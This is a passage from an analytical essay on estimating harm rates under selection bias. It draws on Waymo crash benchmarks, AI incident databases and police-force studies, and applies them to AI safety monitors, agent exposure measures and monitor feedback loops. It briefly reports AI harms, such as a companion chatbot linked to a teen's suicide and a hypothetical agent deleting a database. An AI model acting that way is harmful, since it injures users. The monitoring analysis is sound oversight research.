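Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, provide an outside check. They work for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that insurers fund, and they studied crashes from 2021 to 2024. Federal rules then required companies to report even trivial contact, so the researchers read every crash description and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash to the police. This judgement makes an enormous difference:

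| Waymo crashes included | Number | Per million miles | Compared with humans (4.06) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All driverless crashes in the sample | 372 | 7.4 | 83% higher |
| Definitely or possibly reportable | 64 | 1.28 | 68% lower |
| Definitely reportable | 25 | 0.5 | 88% lower |

The middle row is the published result, and the other two follow from the study's counts. Without the correction for severity, Waymo would look nearly twice as dangerous as human drivers. The correction is necessary because people don't call the police about a scratched bumper, but it relies on three researchers' reading of descriptions that were often vague or partly redacted. In one check that supports their judgments, company reports mentioned police involvement in 68% of the crashes the researchers judged reportable and 16% of those they judged not reportable.

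The benchmark adds more uncertainty than the headline percentages suggest. For San Francisco, Waymo's page puts the human rate of injury crashes at 6.71 per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues put it at 1.27. Waymo corrects for unreported crashes and concentrates on the dense streets its taxis use. Teoh and colleagues do neither, and they cover a different period and include Oakland and other surrounding cities. Waymo's taxis have about 90% fewer injury crashes than its own benchmark and 76% fewer than the other, so the direction of the result is much more certain than its size. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) argues that exposure-adjusted studies are generally stronger evidence than incident reports, but that their reliability is limited by the quality of the benchmark.

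Insurance claims are another check, since they don't depend on anyone calling the police. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites a comparison in which Waymo had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers. Waymo took part in that research too, but claims data have different weaknesses from police records, so the agreement between methods is reassuring.

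Vehicle miles also include miles driven with nobody in the car. In the IIHS study, 31 of the 64 Waymo cars in reportable crashes were empty, so they had no occupants to injure. Teoh and colleagues acknowledge that this is one reason for Waymo's low injury rate. Having fewer people at risk benefits the public, unless empty taxis add to traffic, but it isn't evidence of better driving.

Measuring rare outcomes takes far more exposure. Human drivers in the IIHS data were involved in about one fatal crash per 45 million miles. An average human driver would have had about one in the 50 million miles Waymo drove, so Waymo's record of none was uninformative. Even over 271 million miles, an average driver would have only about six. CleanTechnica's *Why autonomous vehicles need billions of miles* (2025) argues on similar grounds that proving safety across many environments will take billions of miles.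 The existing mileage is ample, though, for injuries of any severity.

People also disagree about which human drivers to use as the benchmark. Miller disputes a report by the group Impact NYC, which found that Waymo has more crashes with serious injuries or deaths than New York's for-hire drivers. Professional drivers are a reasonable comparison for a taxi service, but New York isn't among the five areas in Waymo's mileage figures. By Waymo's benchmarks, the human injury crash rate in San Francisco is more than three times that in Phoenix, so a difference between cities can easily reflect the roads rather than the drivers.

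None of this is possible for the other companies, because operators must report crashes but not mileage, and only Waymo publishes enough mileage data. Cruise, a rival that stopped driverless operations in October 2023, had 41 reportable driverless crashes in the IIHS data against Waymo's 64, but nobody outside Cruise can convert its count into a crash rate. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) concludes that the present system isn't good enough for continuous monitoring as fleets expand.

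### Checking a news database against mandatory reports

California requires companies that test self-driving cars to report both collisions and mileage. In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) used these reports to test how much can be learned from the AI Incident Database without such data. They borrowed the idea of phases from epidemic surveillance, where officials must act on incomplete case counts. The phases describe whether a type of AI incident is absent from the record, rare, expanding rapidly, endemic (with or without effective controls), or rare again because controls are working.

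The researchers applied the same classification rules to monthly incidents in the database and to monthly collisions reported to California's Department of Motor Vehicles. Over 85 months, the two series gave the same phase 15.3% of the time, compared with 9.7% expected by chance. Cohen's kappa expresses this as the share of the possible improvement over chance:

kappa = (0.153 − 0.097) ÷ (1 − 0.097) = 0.062

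A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. The two series agreed in 13 months, when about 8 would have agreed by chance. Late reporting doesn't explain the failure, because shifting one series by up to six months in either direction never produced a significant correlation.

The two records could not have agreed in more than 46% of the months, because the database had no self-driving incidents in the other 54%, and the rules put those months in a phase that never occurred in California's larger record. The database also differs in scope, since it includes Teslas under human supervision and some events outside California. The result is a good reason not to infer trends from a few news stories a month, but it doesn't show that a news database with many more incidents would do as badly.

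The comparison also uses collision counts rather than rates, so even perfect agreement wouldn't have shown that the database tracks risk. Abraham and colleagues agree that phases in principle require a rate. In the four years with mileage data, they found that incident counts were flat while incidents per million miles declined. They take this as a sign that the volume of incidents is due to growing use rather than growing danger. The decline isn't statistically significant (p = 0.274), so the data are also compatible with no change in risk.

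They had more success reading the incident reports, which they used to date Cruise's arrival in California to June 2022 and its departure to October 2023. Those dates matched important changes in collisions. But they already knew the industry, so this wasn't a blind test, and they acknowledge that they had identified changes in how many cars were on the road. The method suits a few large fleets under government permits. It would be much harder to apply to deepfakes, their other case, because anyone can run the software and the best measure of exposure they could find was the code's popularity on GitHub.

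### Choosing a mile for language models

A language model has no obvious equivalent of the mile. Each of the usual units can change even when the system behaves as safely as before.

| Unit | Harms it suits | What can distort the rate |
|---|---|---|
| Users | Harms that build up in one person, such as dependence | Each person uses the system more |
| Conversations | Bad advice in answer to a request | Conversations get longer |
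| Tokens | Few harms directly; mainly a measure of computing load | Models reason at greater length |
| Tool calls | Harmful actions, such as deleting files | Agents split the same work into smaller steps |
| Agent hours | Harms while an agent works unattended | Agents get faster, or several work in parallel |

The choice of exposure measure matters most for agents, because the length of their runs can change a lot from year to year. For example, a company's agents might complete the same number of runs two years in a row, but with runs eight times as long in the second year.

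| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Average length | 30 minutes | 4 hours |
| Agent hours | 5,000 | 40,000 |
| Tool calls | 500,000 | 8,000,000 |
| Harmful events | 20 | 80 |
| Harm per 1,000 runs | 2 | 8 |
| Harm per 1,000 hours | 4 | 2 |
| Harm per million tool calls | 40 | 10 |

Harm per run has quadrupled, harm per hour has halved and harm per tool call has fallen by three quarters. All three are correct, and a simple identity connects the first two:

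harm per run = harm per hour × hours per run

The hourly rate of harm halved while runs became eight times as long, so harm per run quadrupled (8 ÷ 2 = 4). Harm per run rises whenever run length grows by a larger factor than the hourly rate falls.

Whether the agents in this example became safer depends on how much the longer runs accomplish. If a four-hour run does the work of eight half-hour runs, harmful events fell from 16 to 8 per 1,000 four-hour blocks of work, so the risk has halved. If the agent now takes four hours to do a task that used to take 30 minutes, the risk per task has quadrupled. Measuring harm per completed task would distinguish these cases, but tasks vary in size much more than miles do, and somebody has to judge whether the agent completed them.

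An hourly average also treats every hour as equally risky. An agent might be more likely to go wrong late in a long run, after it has lost track of an early instruction. A provider could check by dividing the number of harmful events in each hour of a run by the number of runs still going in that hour. This requires the timing of every run, including harmless ones, so it can't be done with an incident database.

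In the Florida data, most driving gave police no reason to write a ticket. Similarly, most tool calls give an agent no chance to do damage. For deletions, the best denominator is the number of actions taken with permission to delete. If every action counted, a surge in harmless read-only actions would make the agent look safer. Each type of harm therefore needs its own denominator, and a provider can't combine the resulting rates into one figure without deciding how to weight them.

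When agents work in groups, an analyst has to choose between counting events and counting the agents involved, just as with crashes and crashed vehicles. If ten agents work on one task and together delete a database, the analyst can count one harmful task among all tasks, or ten agents involved among all agent runs. Dividing one event by ten runs would make the system look ten times safer than a single agent that did the same damage on the same task.

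Comparing an agent with people would need corrections like Waymo's, because an agent's log may contain every wrong refund it issues, while a human clerk's small mistakes mostly go unrecorded. Comparing the agent's log with complaints about the clerk would repeat the error in the first row of the IIHS table, where trivial contacts made Waymo look worse than human drivers.

Outsiders don't have the data for most of these calculations. Analysts have so far used broad usage figures, such as OpenAI's weekly users and estimates of ChatGPT's message volume. OpenAI's figure for the share of weekly users who show signs of suicidal planning or intent comes closer to a count of opportunities for harm, but it counts people rather than conversations, so someone who talks to the chatbot about suicide every night counts the same as someone who raises the subject once.

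The provider's log can also record the number and length of agent runs, the tools each agent used and with what permissions, and whether a person approved its actions. The provider can break these figures down by model version and country. Teoh and colleagues want operators to publish mileage by month and location, separately for driverless and supervised driving. The equivalent for agents would be monthly runs, hours and tool calls for each product, with separate totals for actions that a person approved and actions that nobody checked.

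## How cases enter the log, and what that hides

Even when good usage data supply the denominator of a harm rate, the numerator includes only the harms that somebody recorded. The route from a harm to a public database can be divided into six stages, and a case can drop out at any of them.

| Stage | What has to happen | Harms often lost |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Somebody notices the harm | Slow-building harms, such as dependence on a chatbot |
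| Attribution | Somebody connects it to an AI system | Scams that use a cloned voice, rejections by hidden screening software |
| Recording | Somebody writes it down | Near misses, private or embarrassing harms |
| Disclosure | Whoever holds the record lets others see it | Cases known only to the company |
| Capture | A database picks it up | Harms that the press ignores |
| Scope | It fits the database's definition | Diffuse harms with no single event |

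Sudden, visible harms are the most likely to get through all six. Mengesha and colleagues note that news-based databases under-represent chronic and diffuse harms. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) coded 1,331 public incidents involving children. One concerned a fourteen-year-old who talked to a companion chatbot for months before dying by suicide. In such a case no single message has to look dangerous, so a monitor that checks messages one at a time can miss it. This case became public after a death, but when a child merely becomes dependent on a chatbot, there is no event to report.

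Sometimes several people each see part of a harm. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) makes the general point that no single actor can see every sign. In Almendralejo, Spain, in 2023, students used a commercial app to make fake nude images of classmates, which circulated in messaging groups. The girls pictured had never used the app. Its provider could see at most the requests, while the school could see the images but might not know which software had made them.

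Near misses tend to go unrecorded. In 2025 an AI weapons detector at a school near Baltimore mistook a student's bag of chips for a gun, and armed police handcuffed the student. If a guard had looked at the picture and dismissed the alarm, the same error would probably not have become public. Aviation has a confidential system for reporting near misses, but Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, note that health care AI and content moderation have nothing as standardised. Companies also record cases they never publish, and Ezell and colleagues point out that outsiders can't analyse them.

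Databases that rely on the press miss whatever the press doesn't report, and Allmendinger and colleagues warn that this reliance over-represents large, English-speaking companies. Other harms are missing because they are too common to be news. Mengesha and colleagues give sexual deepfakes as an example of a harm that calls for population surveys instead of incident reports.

Researchers then apply their own definitions. Allmendinger and colleagues compared incidents with the risks that companies disclose to the US securities regulator. This left out OpenAI, which doesn't file there, although Alphabet was the only filing company with more incidents than OpenAI.

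The reporting rate is the product of the shares of cases that pass each stage. If 61% pass each of the six stages, about 5% reach the database, which was assistant A's reporting rate in the earlier example. If 54% pass each stage, only about 2.5% reach it, which was assistant B's rate. A modest difference repeated at every stage can therefore double one system's apparent harm relative to another's.

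### Force against people whom police stopped

When cases are missing, researchers often can't make fair comparisons among those that remain, as Knox, Lowe and Mummolo (2020) showed in *Administrative Records Mask Racially Biased Policing*. If race affects whom officers stop, comparing how officers treat the people they stopped gives a biased measure of discrimination, even if the analyst has controlled for every relevant circumstance of the encounter.

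Their argument sorts encounters by what the officer would have done with a white civilian and with a minority civilian in the same circumstances.

| | Would stop a white civilian | Would let a white civilian go |
|---|---|---|
| Would stop a minority civilian | Always-stop, such as an assault | Anti-minority stop, such as jaywalking |
| Would let a minority civilian go | Anti-white stop | Never-stop |

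Recorded stops of minority civilians are a mixture of always-stops, which would have happened whatever the civilian's race, and anti-minority stops, which would not have happened if the civilian had been white. If anti-white stops don't occur, recorded stops of white civilians are all always-stops, so the two groups aren't comparable. Nobody can tell which type a particular minority stop is, because that depends on what the officer would have done with a white civilian in the same situation.

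In a hypothetical city, officers meet 1,000 Black and 1,000 white civilians in identical circumstances. They stop everyone who commits an assault, but of the jaywalkers, they stop only those who are Black. After a stop, the chance that officers use force depends only on the offence.

| | Black civilians | White civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Encounters | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Stopped for assault | 100 | 100 |
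| Stopped for jaywalking | 100 | 0 |
| Force after an assault stop | 40 | 40 |
| Force after a jaywalking stop | 10 | 0 |
| Force per stop | 25% | 40% |
| Force per encounter | 5% | 4% |

Among recorded stops, the rate of force is 15 percentage points higher for white civilians, so officers look harsher towards them. Yet officers used force against 10 Black jaywalkers whom they would have let go had they been white. Comparing only stops for assault removes the apparent bias against white people, since officers used force in 40% of those stops for both groups, but it still leaves out the 10 Black jaywalkers.

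### The missing share

To correct the comparison, the analyst needs a number that stop records don't contain. This is ρ (rho), the share of minority stops that officers would not have made if the civilian had been white. In the invented city it is 50%. The records supply the other quantities:

- Fm is the share of minority stops in which officers used force.
- Fw is the same share for white stops.
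- w is the white share of all stops.

If the stopped minority civilians had been white, officers would have let a share ρ of them go and used force against the rest at the rate Fw. The effect of race on the force they experienced is therefore

Fm − (1 − ρ) × Fw

In the example this is 25% − 50% × 40% = 5%, and 5% of 200 stops is the missing 10 cases.

For all stops together, including those of white civilians, even a known ρ gives only a range:

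lower bound = Fm − Fw + ρ × (1 − w) × Fw

upper bound = lower bound + w × ρ ÷ (1 − ρ) × (Fm − m)

Here m is the lowest possible rate of force in anti-minority stops, which is the larger of 0 and 1 − (1 − Fm) ÷ ρ. The range remains because nobody knows how much force officers would have used against the stopped white civilians if they had belonged to a minority. In the invented city, the bounds are −1.7 and 6.7 percentage points, and the true effect is 3.3 points.

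The method rests on four assumptions:

1. Officers record every use of force, and use none without a stop.
2. They never stop a white civilian where they would let a minority civilian go.
3. Force is at least as likely in always-stops as in anti-minority stops.
4. Once the analyst has controlled for recorded circumstances, encounters with minority and white civilians are alike.

The third assumption fails if the officers most inclined to stop people because of their race are also the most violent. The ordinary comparison can then overstate discrimination across all stops. The formula for minority stops alone doesn't depend on this assumption.

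### The New York estimates

Knox and colleagues applied the method to about 5 million stops by New York police between 2003 and 2013, which the economist Roland Fryer had analysed without it. They took ρ from earlier research on the same city. Gelman, Fagan and Kiss had compared stops with past arrests, and their results implied that differences in crime left 32% of the stops of Black civilians and 35% of the stops of Hispanic civilians unexplained. Goel, Rao and Shroff had calculated hit rates, which implied that the share for Black civilians was at least 34%.

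| Force against Black and Hispanic civilians because of race | Ordinary comparison | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Handcuffings | 10,000 | 56,000 |
| Any force, from laying on hands upwards | 75,000 | 307,000 |
| Share of all force against them | 10% | 39% |

The journal has since published two corrections. *Erratum* (2020) lowers the minimum number of extra cases in which officers pushed Hispanic suspects against a wall from 26 to 22 per 1,000 encounters, or from eleven to nine times the ordinary estimate. *Corrigendum* (2026) reports that, because of a coding error, the table of effects per 1,000 encounters used a ρ of 35% for Black civilians instead of the 32% stated in the article. This seems to explain why the table gave a minimum of 16.6 extra handcuffings of Black civilians while the text gave 15.5.

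*Corrigendum* doesn't mention the totals above. The adjustment is proportional to ρ, so even if the same error had affected all of them, they would fall only to about 52,000 handcuffings and 37% of the force used. The choice of ρ matters far more. If ρ were 10%, just under a fifth of the force used would count as discriminatory. Stop records can't rule out a ρ of 10%, because they are compatible with almost any value.

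Knox and colleagues found a second layer of selection in Fryer's analysis. To study the most severe force, the analysis dropped every stop in which officers used only milder force. For batons and pepper spray, this removed 99.8% of all uses of force from the comparison.

### The officer and the prosecutor

In *A Causal Framework for Observational Studies of Discrimination* (2020), Gaebler, Cai and colleagues argue that a record containing only selected cases can still support a fair comparison. Their main example is a prosecutor who decides whether to charge people whom the police have already arrested, perhaps unfairly. Because the arrest came before the prosecutor opened the file, an analyst can, without knowing who escaped arrest, ask whether the prosecutor would have decided differently if the same file had described someone of another race.

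The comparison is valid under a condition they call subset ignorability:

Y(z) ⊥ Z | X, M = 1

Z is the person's race as the prosecutor perceives it, and Y(z) is the decision the prosecutor would make if they perceived race z. X is the information the analyst controls for, M = 1 means the person was arrested, and ⊥ means "is statistically independent of". The formula means that, among arrested people with the same X, the race the prosecutor actually perceives is unrelated to what they would decide if they perceived any given race.

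The analyst then compares charging rates within each group of matching files and averages the differences, weighting each group by its size. Every group must include people of both races. The condition fails if, for example, prosecutors also read witness statements that the analyst never sees and are more common in white people's cases.

Knox, Lowe and Mummolo (2020) called subset ignorability a "knife-edge" condition in their rejoinder that August, *Can Racial Bias in Policing Be Credibly Estimated*. Suppose officers stop minority civilians for assault and jaywalking but white civilians only for assault, and the record doesn't distinguish the offences. Subset ignorability then requires officers to be exactly as violent towards jaywalkers as towards attackers. In other cases it requires separate errors to cancel exactly. They also conceded that their first article had used "necessary" loosely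 about its own assumptions.

Each side is right about its own example. When one officer decides both whether to stop someone and whether to use force, the officer's suspicion influences both decisions and is never fully recorded. Gaebler and colleagues also acknowledge that discrimination in officers' use of force is hard to measure, but their reason is that it is hard to imagine the civilian's perceived race changing between two decisions made by the same officer. A prosecutor who sees only a file decides from information the analyst also has. No hidden cause then links the prosecutor's decision to the officer's, so the condition can hold without biases happening to cancel out. The rejoinder accepts that the comparison is unbiased in such a case.

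The two sides also measure different things. In the invented city, officers don't discriminate once they have stopped someone, so the correct answer to Gaebler and colleagues' question is zero, while the correct answer to Knox and colleagues' question is 10 cases of force. The ordinary comparison showed a bias against white civilians, which is the wrong answer to both questions.

### A ratio that avoids the missing share

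Zhao, Keele and colleagues (2022), in *A Note on Posttreatment Selection in Studying Racial Discrimination in Policing*, replace ρ with a quantity that is easier to approximate. They estimate how many times higher the risk of force per encounter is for a minority civilian:

risk ratio = (Fm ÷ Fw) × (minority stops ÷ white stops) ÷ (minority encounters ÷ white encounters)

For the invented city this gives 0.625 × 2 ÷ 1 = 1.25, which is the ratio of the true rates, 5% and 4%. The formula doesn't require the second or third assumption. It requires the racial mix of encounters but not their total number.

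In New York's data, the ordinary ratio for Black and white civilians is 1.29. Adjustment raises it to 13.6 if the racial mix comes from a population survey of the metropolitan area, and to 32.3 if it comes from a national survey about contact with police. The higher figure is probably too high, since Black people make up a smaller share of the country than of New York. Both adjustments still have the benchmark problem, because neither survey counts the people whom officers actually saw. The census found only 25 residents in the precinct that covers Central Park, and they are a poor guide to the people police meet there.

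Zhao and colleagues acknowledge these limits and say they had no data on behaviour that might have explained part of the gap. Their more secure result is that the true ratio is at least 1.29, if encounters are otherwise comparable and officers are on average readier to stop Black civilians. A more precise estimate requires data on encounters that didn't lead to a stop. Knox and colleagues suggest using highway cameras, which photograph passing cars whether or not police pull them over.

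### Severity in flagged conversations

The same kind of mixture can mislead a provider that compares the severity of flagged conversations from two AI systems. Suppose the monitor has access to the written reasoning of system P but not of system Q. It flags many mild problems in P because the reasoning reveals them, but it misses similar problems in Q. Reviewers then rate 10% of P's flagged conversations as severe and 15% of Q's, so Q looks worse.

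In this hypothetical case, ρ is the share of P's flags that the monitor would not have raised if P's reasoning had been hidden. If those extra flags are no more severe than the others, the severe share among P's comparable flags lies between 10% and 10% ÷ (1 − ρ). At a ρ of 50%, the upper limit is 20% and Q's 15% falls inside the range, so it is unclear which system's flagged conversations are worse. Q's are definitely worse only if ρ is below a third.

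A provider can measure ρ much more easily than a police researcher can. The researcher cannot repeat a street encounter with a civilian of another race, but the provider can hide P's reasoning and rerun the monitor on the same conversations. The share of flags that disappear is ρ, and reviewers can compare the remaining flags with Q's. This test cannot be run on a public database, where ρ depends on what journalists would have done with the same story about another company.

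Gaebler and colleagues' argument applies to the reviewers, whose role is like the prosecutor's. If the reviewers judge severity from a transcript that the analyst also has, the analyst can test whether they rate similar transcripts more harshly when P's name is attached. This test would reveal bias in the ratings, but it would not show which system does more harm.

Officers rarely use force on someone they haven't stopped, so Knox and colleagues can treat everyone who wasn't stopped as having experienced none. This assumption doesn't carry over to harm in AI conversations, because a conversation can do serious harm without the monitor flagging it. Knox and colleagues' full formulas therefore suit outcomes that only follow a flag, such as account bans. When the outcome is harm, even a fair comparison of flagged conversations leaves out the harm the monitor missed.

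### Bounds on assistants A and B

When nobody can measure the selection, an analyst can still ask how much it could matter. Rearranging the earlier identity gives

harm rate = recorded incidents ÷ (exposure × reporting rate)

Assistant A has 100 public reports from 10 million conversations, and B has 16 from 2 million. The table shows the harm rates that these counts imply at different reporting rates.

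| Reporting rate | A, harms per 10,000 conversations | B, harms per 10,000 conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 8 |
| 2.5% | 4 | 3.2 |
| 5% | 2 | 1.6 |
| 10% | 1 | 0.8 |

If an outsider knows only that each reporting rate is between 1% and 10%, A's harm rate could be anywhere from 1 to 10 per 10,000 and B's anywhere from 0.8 to 8, so the outsider can't tell which is higher. A has 1.25 times as many reports per conversation as B, so B has the higher harm rate if A's reporting rate is more than 1.25 times B's. In the example, it is twice B's.

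The providers' logs narrow the ranges considerably. Reviewers confirmed 1,200 harmful conversations for A and 480 for B, so the harm rates are at least 1.2 and 2.4 per 10,000. If the providers also know that each monitor catches at least half of all harmful conversations, the rates can't exceed 2.4 for A and 4.8 for B, so B is at least as harmful as A. A rough minimum for the catch rate is therefore enough to rank A and B, but finding one would take something like a random audit.

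### Published bounds for AI incidents

Mengesha and colleagues treat the harms recorded in a public database as a lower bound on the true total, and they use the error factors described earlier to set a 95% range around each estimate. If experts can't narrow a quantity to within a factor of 100, the analyst gives no estimate.

In their case study on chatbots and self-harm, the lower bound is too far below the researchers' estimate to add much, and it is less reliable than it appears. A language model judged that the 12 matching entries for 2025 in the AI Incident Database represented between 10,014 and 110,025 harms, while the researchers estimated 4 million. Nearly all of the harms in the model's range came from two entries, one reporting OpenAI's figures on users who show signs of suicidal thinking and the other an assessment of chatbot personas that promote harm. Neither is a count of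 conversations in which a chatbot responded badly to a user. Three more entries described safety tests, and only six concerned individual people.

Logs can also count the same case more than once. The researchers found 77 matching entries for 2025 in the OECD's monitor, but only three separate cases remained after they removed duplicates and stories that described many cases at once. A recorded count is a true minimum only if every entry is a distinct harm of the kind being counted.

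Srivastava and Sah propose two other tools for incident databases but don't apply them to any data. The first is a set of bounds from the economist Charles Manski, which widen as the share of unreported incidents grows. The second is the E-value, which measures how strong a hidden factor would have to be to explain away an observed risk ratio RR:

E-value = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

For A and B, the apparent ratio of 1.25 gives an E-value of about 1.8. This means that a hidden factor could explain the whole gap only if it were linked to both the choice of assistant and the risk of harm by a ratio of at least 1.8 each. But the E-value is the wrong test for unequal reporting, because a reporting rate 1.25 times as high is enough to produce the same gap. Quoting it would make A's apparent lead look more robust than it is.

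### Feedback from the record

Selection bias can also grow if people use the record to decide where to look next. Predictive policing software forecasts where crime will occur, and police use the forecasts to plan patrols. If the software learns from arrests, its forecasts partly reflect where officers have already been.

If two districts have equal crime, but 60 officers patrol the north and 40 the south, and each officer makes one arrest a year, the north will have 60 arrests and the south 40. If the police assign next year's patrols in proportion to arrests, they will send 60 and 40 officers again and record the same numbers. A forecast based on those arrests will look accurate every year, and the imbalance will persist. If the police instead respond to the apparent hot spot by sending 80 officers north, the gap will widen to 80 arrests against 20. Records of crimes that residents report,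 such as burglary, are less affected because they depend less on patrols.

A provider can create a similar loop by retraining its monitor on the monitor's own confirmed flags. Suppose some of A's 2,000 harmful conversations contain explicit signs of danger, while in the rest harm builds up gradually.

| | Explicit | Gradual |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful conversations | 1,250 | 750 |
| Flagged and confirmed | 1,150 | 50 |
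| Missed | 100 | 700 |

The provider uses the 1,200 confirmed cases as examples of harm and treats unflagged conversations as harmless. Gradual cases make up 37.5% of the real harm but only 4% of those examples of harm. For each gradual case labelled "harmful", the training data contain 14 others labelled "harmless". A new monitor trained on these data may well stop flagging gradual cases altogether.

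Suppose the monitor now misses all 750 gradual cases, but catches 50 more explicit cases and raises 1,000 fewer false alarms. Confirmed cases stay at 1,200 while flags fall from 4,000 to 3,000, so the hit rate rises from 30% to 40%. The provider has good reason to think the monitor has improved. If the provider also uses the confirmed cases to correct the assistant, explicit harm will fall and the log will look better still, while gradual harm continues.

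User complaints could return some gradual cases to the training data, but people may not notice a harm that builds up slowly. A random sample of conversations is a more reliable source of examples because it doesn't depend on what the previous monitor flagged.

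## Comparing hit rates among flagged cases

Researchers can compare hit rates between racial groups without knowing how many people were on the road. The outcome test, which makes this comparison, became popular largely for that reason.

The economist Gary Becker worked out the logic of comparing hit rates for mortgage lending. Earlier studies had compared how often banks approved minority and white applicants with similar incomes and credit histories. Becker (1993), in *Nobel Lecture*, argued that researchers should instead compare how profitable the loans were. A bank that discriminates accepts barely profitable white applicants and rejects Black applicants who look just as good. The Black applicants it accepts are therefore a stronger group, and the bank should earn more on their loans.

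Bias has the opposite effect on outcomes in police searches from the one it has in lending, because a search is a burden and a loan is a benefit. If officers search Black drivers on weaker suspicion, a larger share of those searches will find nothing. *Outcome Tests of Racial Disparities in Police Practices* (Ayres, 2002) treats the hit rate as strong evidence of how much suspicion police require, on average, before they search.

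The outcome test also does not require the analyst to know what the officer saw. Nervous behaviour might lead an officer to search, but few records mention it reliably. If such signs are more common in one group, comparing search rates will be misleading. They affect hit rates only through what the search finds, since an officer with good reasons to search will tend to find something.

The same hit rates can support opposite arguments. When the plaintiffs in the Maryland case returned to court in 1996, their lawyers noted that state police had found contraband in 28.4% of searches of Black motorists and 28.8% of searches of white motorists. They argued that police therefore didn't need to search so many more Black motorists to catch drug carriers. By Becker's logic, the same figures suggest that police applied the same threshold to everyone. Neither conclusion follows from the percentages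 alone, because a hit rate is an average across searches.

### One threshold, two hit rates

A monitor's threshold is the lowest risk it flags, but its hit rate depends on all the cases it flags, including those far above the threshold. In the example of the invented assistants A and B, both monitors flag a conversation if the probability of harm, judged from what the monitor can see, is at least 20%. The flagged conversations are either blatant, with a 60% risk, or borderline, with a risk of exactly 20%.

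| | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged at 60% risk | 1,000 | 600 |
| Harmful among these | 600 | 360 |
| Flagged at 20% risk | 3,000 | 600 |
| Harmful among these | 600 | 120 |
| All flagged | 4,000 | 1,200 |
| All confirmed harmful | 1,200 | 480 |
| Hit rate | 30% | 40% |

The thresholds for A and B are identical. The whole gap in hit rates arises because three quarters of A's flags are borderline, compared with half of B's. Because of this problem, called infra-marginality, an analyst who applied the outcome test would wrongly conclude that A's monitor flags on weaker evidence.

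Equal hit rates can mislead too. Suppose B's provider halves the threshold to 10%, which adds 600 flagged conversations with a 10% risk, 60 of them harmful. B's monitor now has 540 hits from 1,800 flags, or 30%, the same as A's. The outcome test would show no difference in standards, although B's threshold is now half of A's.

The matching hit rates don't mean that the assistants do equal harm either. The hit rate is only one of three quantities that determine the harm rate:

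harm rate = flag rate × hit rate ÷ share of harmful conversations that the monitor catches

For A, this gives 4 per 10,000 × 30% ÷ 60%, or 2 per 10,000. For B with the lower threshold, it gives 9 per 10,000 × 30% ÷ 84%, or 3.2 per 10,000. B is still 1.6 times as harmful per conversation.

### When offenders respond to the police

Infra-marginality would disappear if every flagged case carried the same risk, because the average case and the borderline case would then be alike. Knowles, Persico and Todd (2001) argued in *Racial Bias in Motor Vehicle Searches* that something like this happens in vehicle searches because drivers respond to the police.

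In their model, a driver gains v from carrying drugs if no search takes place and loses j if police search the car. If police search drivers of that type with probability γ (gamma), the expected gain from carrying is

(1 − γ) × v − γ × j

This is zero when γ = v ÷ (v + j). Every driver of that type carries if police search less often than that, because carrying is then worthwhile, and none carry if police search more often.

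Officers prefer to search whichever type of driver is most likely to have drugs. If one type carried drugs more often than the others, officers would concentrate on it until carrying was no longer worthwhile for those drivers. Drivers and officers stop changing their behaviour only when every type that police search is equally likely to carry. At that shared probability, a find is just likely enough to make a search worthwhile for the officer. An officer prejudiced against one race considers searches of its members worthwhile at a lower probability, and so accepts a lower hit rate for them.

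For example, suppose drivers of new cars stand to lose nine times what they would gain from carrying (v = 1, j = 9). Police need to search 10% of them to remove the incentive. If drivers of old cars stand to gain three times as much as drivers of new cars, with the same loss (v = 3, j = 9), police need to search 25% of them. Officers then search old cars 2.5 times as often, with the same hit rate for both. Innocent drivers of old cars are searched more often even though no officer is prejudiced. Knowles and colleagues call this statistical discrimination when the two types are races, and Ayres notes that outcome tests are poorly suited to detecting it.

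In the 1999 working paper, Knowles and colleagues used data from the Maryland lawsuit to analyse nearly 1,600 vehicle searches on Interstate 95 between 1995 and 1999. Black drivers made up 63% of those searched, but only about 18% of the motorists on the road.

| Drivers searched | Number | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 1,002 | 34% |
| White | 463 | 32% |
| Hispanic | 97 | 11% |

The difference in hit rates between Black and white drivers could easily be due to chance (p = 0.33), so it is not evidence of prejudice against Black drivers. The much lower rate for Hispanic drivers does imply prejudice under the model, though it comes from only 97 searches.

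The definition of a hit affects that conclusion. Knowles and colleagues counted any amount of an illegal drug, such as marijuana or cocaine, as a hit. They noticed that Hispanic drivers who had drugs tended to have very large quantities, although there were too few of these cases to be sure. If officers care about quantity, they may reasonably accept fewer finds in exchange for bigger ones. Similarly, an AI provider should tolerate a much lower hit rate in a monitor for help with biological weapons than in one for insults, so a difference between their hit rates doesn't show that the provider was careless.

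### Objections to the model

The model assumes police can search any type of driver as often as they like. Dharmapala and Ross (2003), in a critique with the same main title, *Racial Bias in Motor Vehicle Searches*, point out that police never see most cars. If police see only 20% of cars and search every old one they see, an old car has a 20% chance of being searched, which is below the 25% needed to deter its driver. Drivers of old cars will therefore always carry drugs, and officers will search every old car they see.

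If some drivers always carry drugs, a group's hit rate depends on how many such drivers it contains. Suppose a tenth of the Black drivers whom police search always carry drugs, but none of the white drivers do. If officers are unprejudiced and find drugs on 30% of everyone else they search, the hit rates will be 37% for Black drivers and 30% for white drivers. Equal hit rates of 30% would then be evidence of prejudice, because officers would be finding drugs on only 22% of the other Black drivers they search.

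Dharmapala and Ross also allowed for offences of different severity. They found that the Maryland data on Black men were consistent with prejudice against them, no prejudice, or prejudice in their favour, depending on which drivers the police can deter. Splitting the searches by time of day didn't show which was correct, because the results fitted none of the possibilities they had considered.

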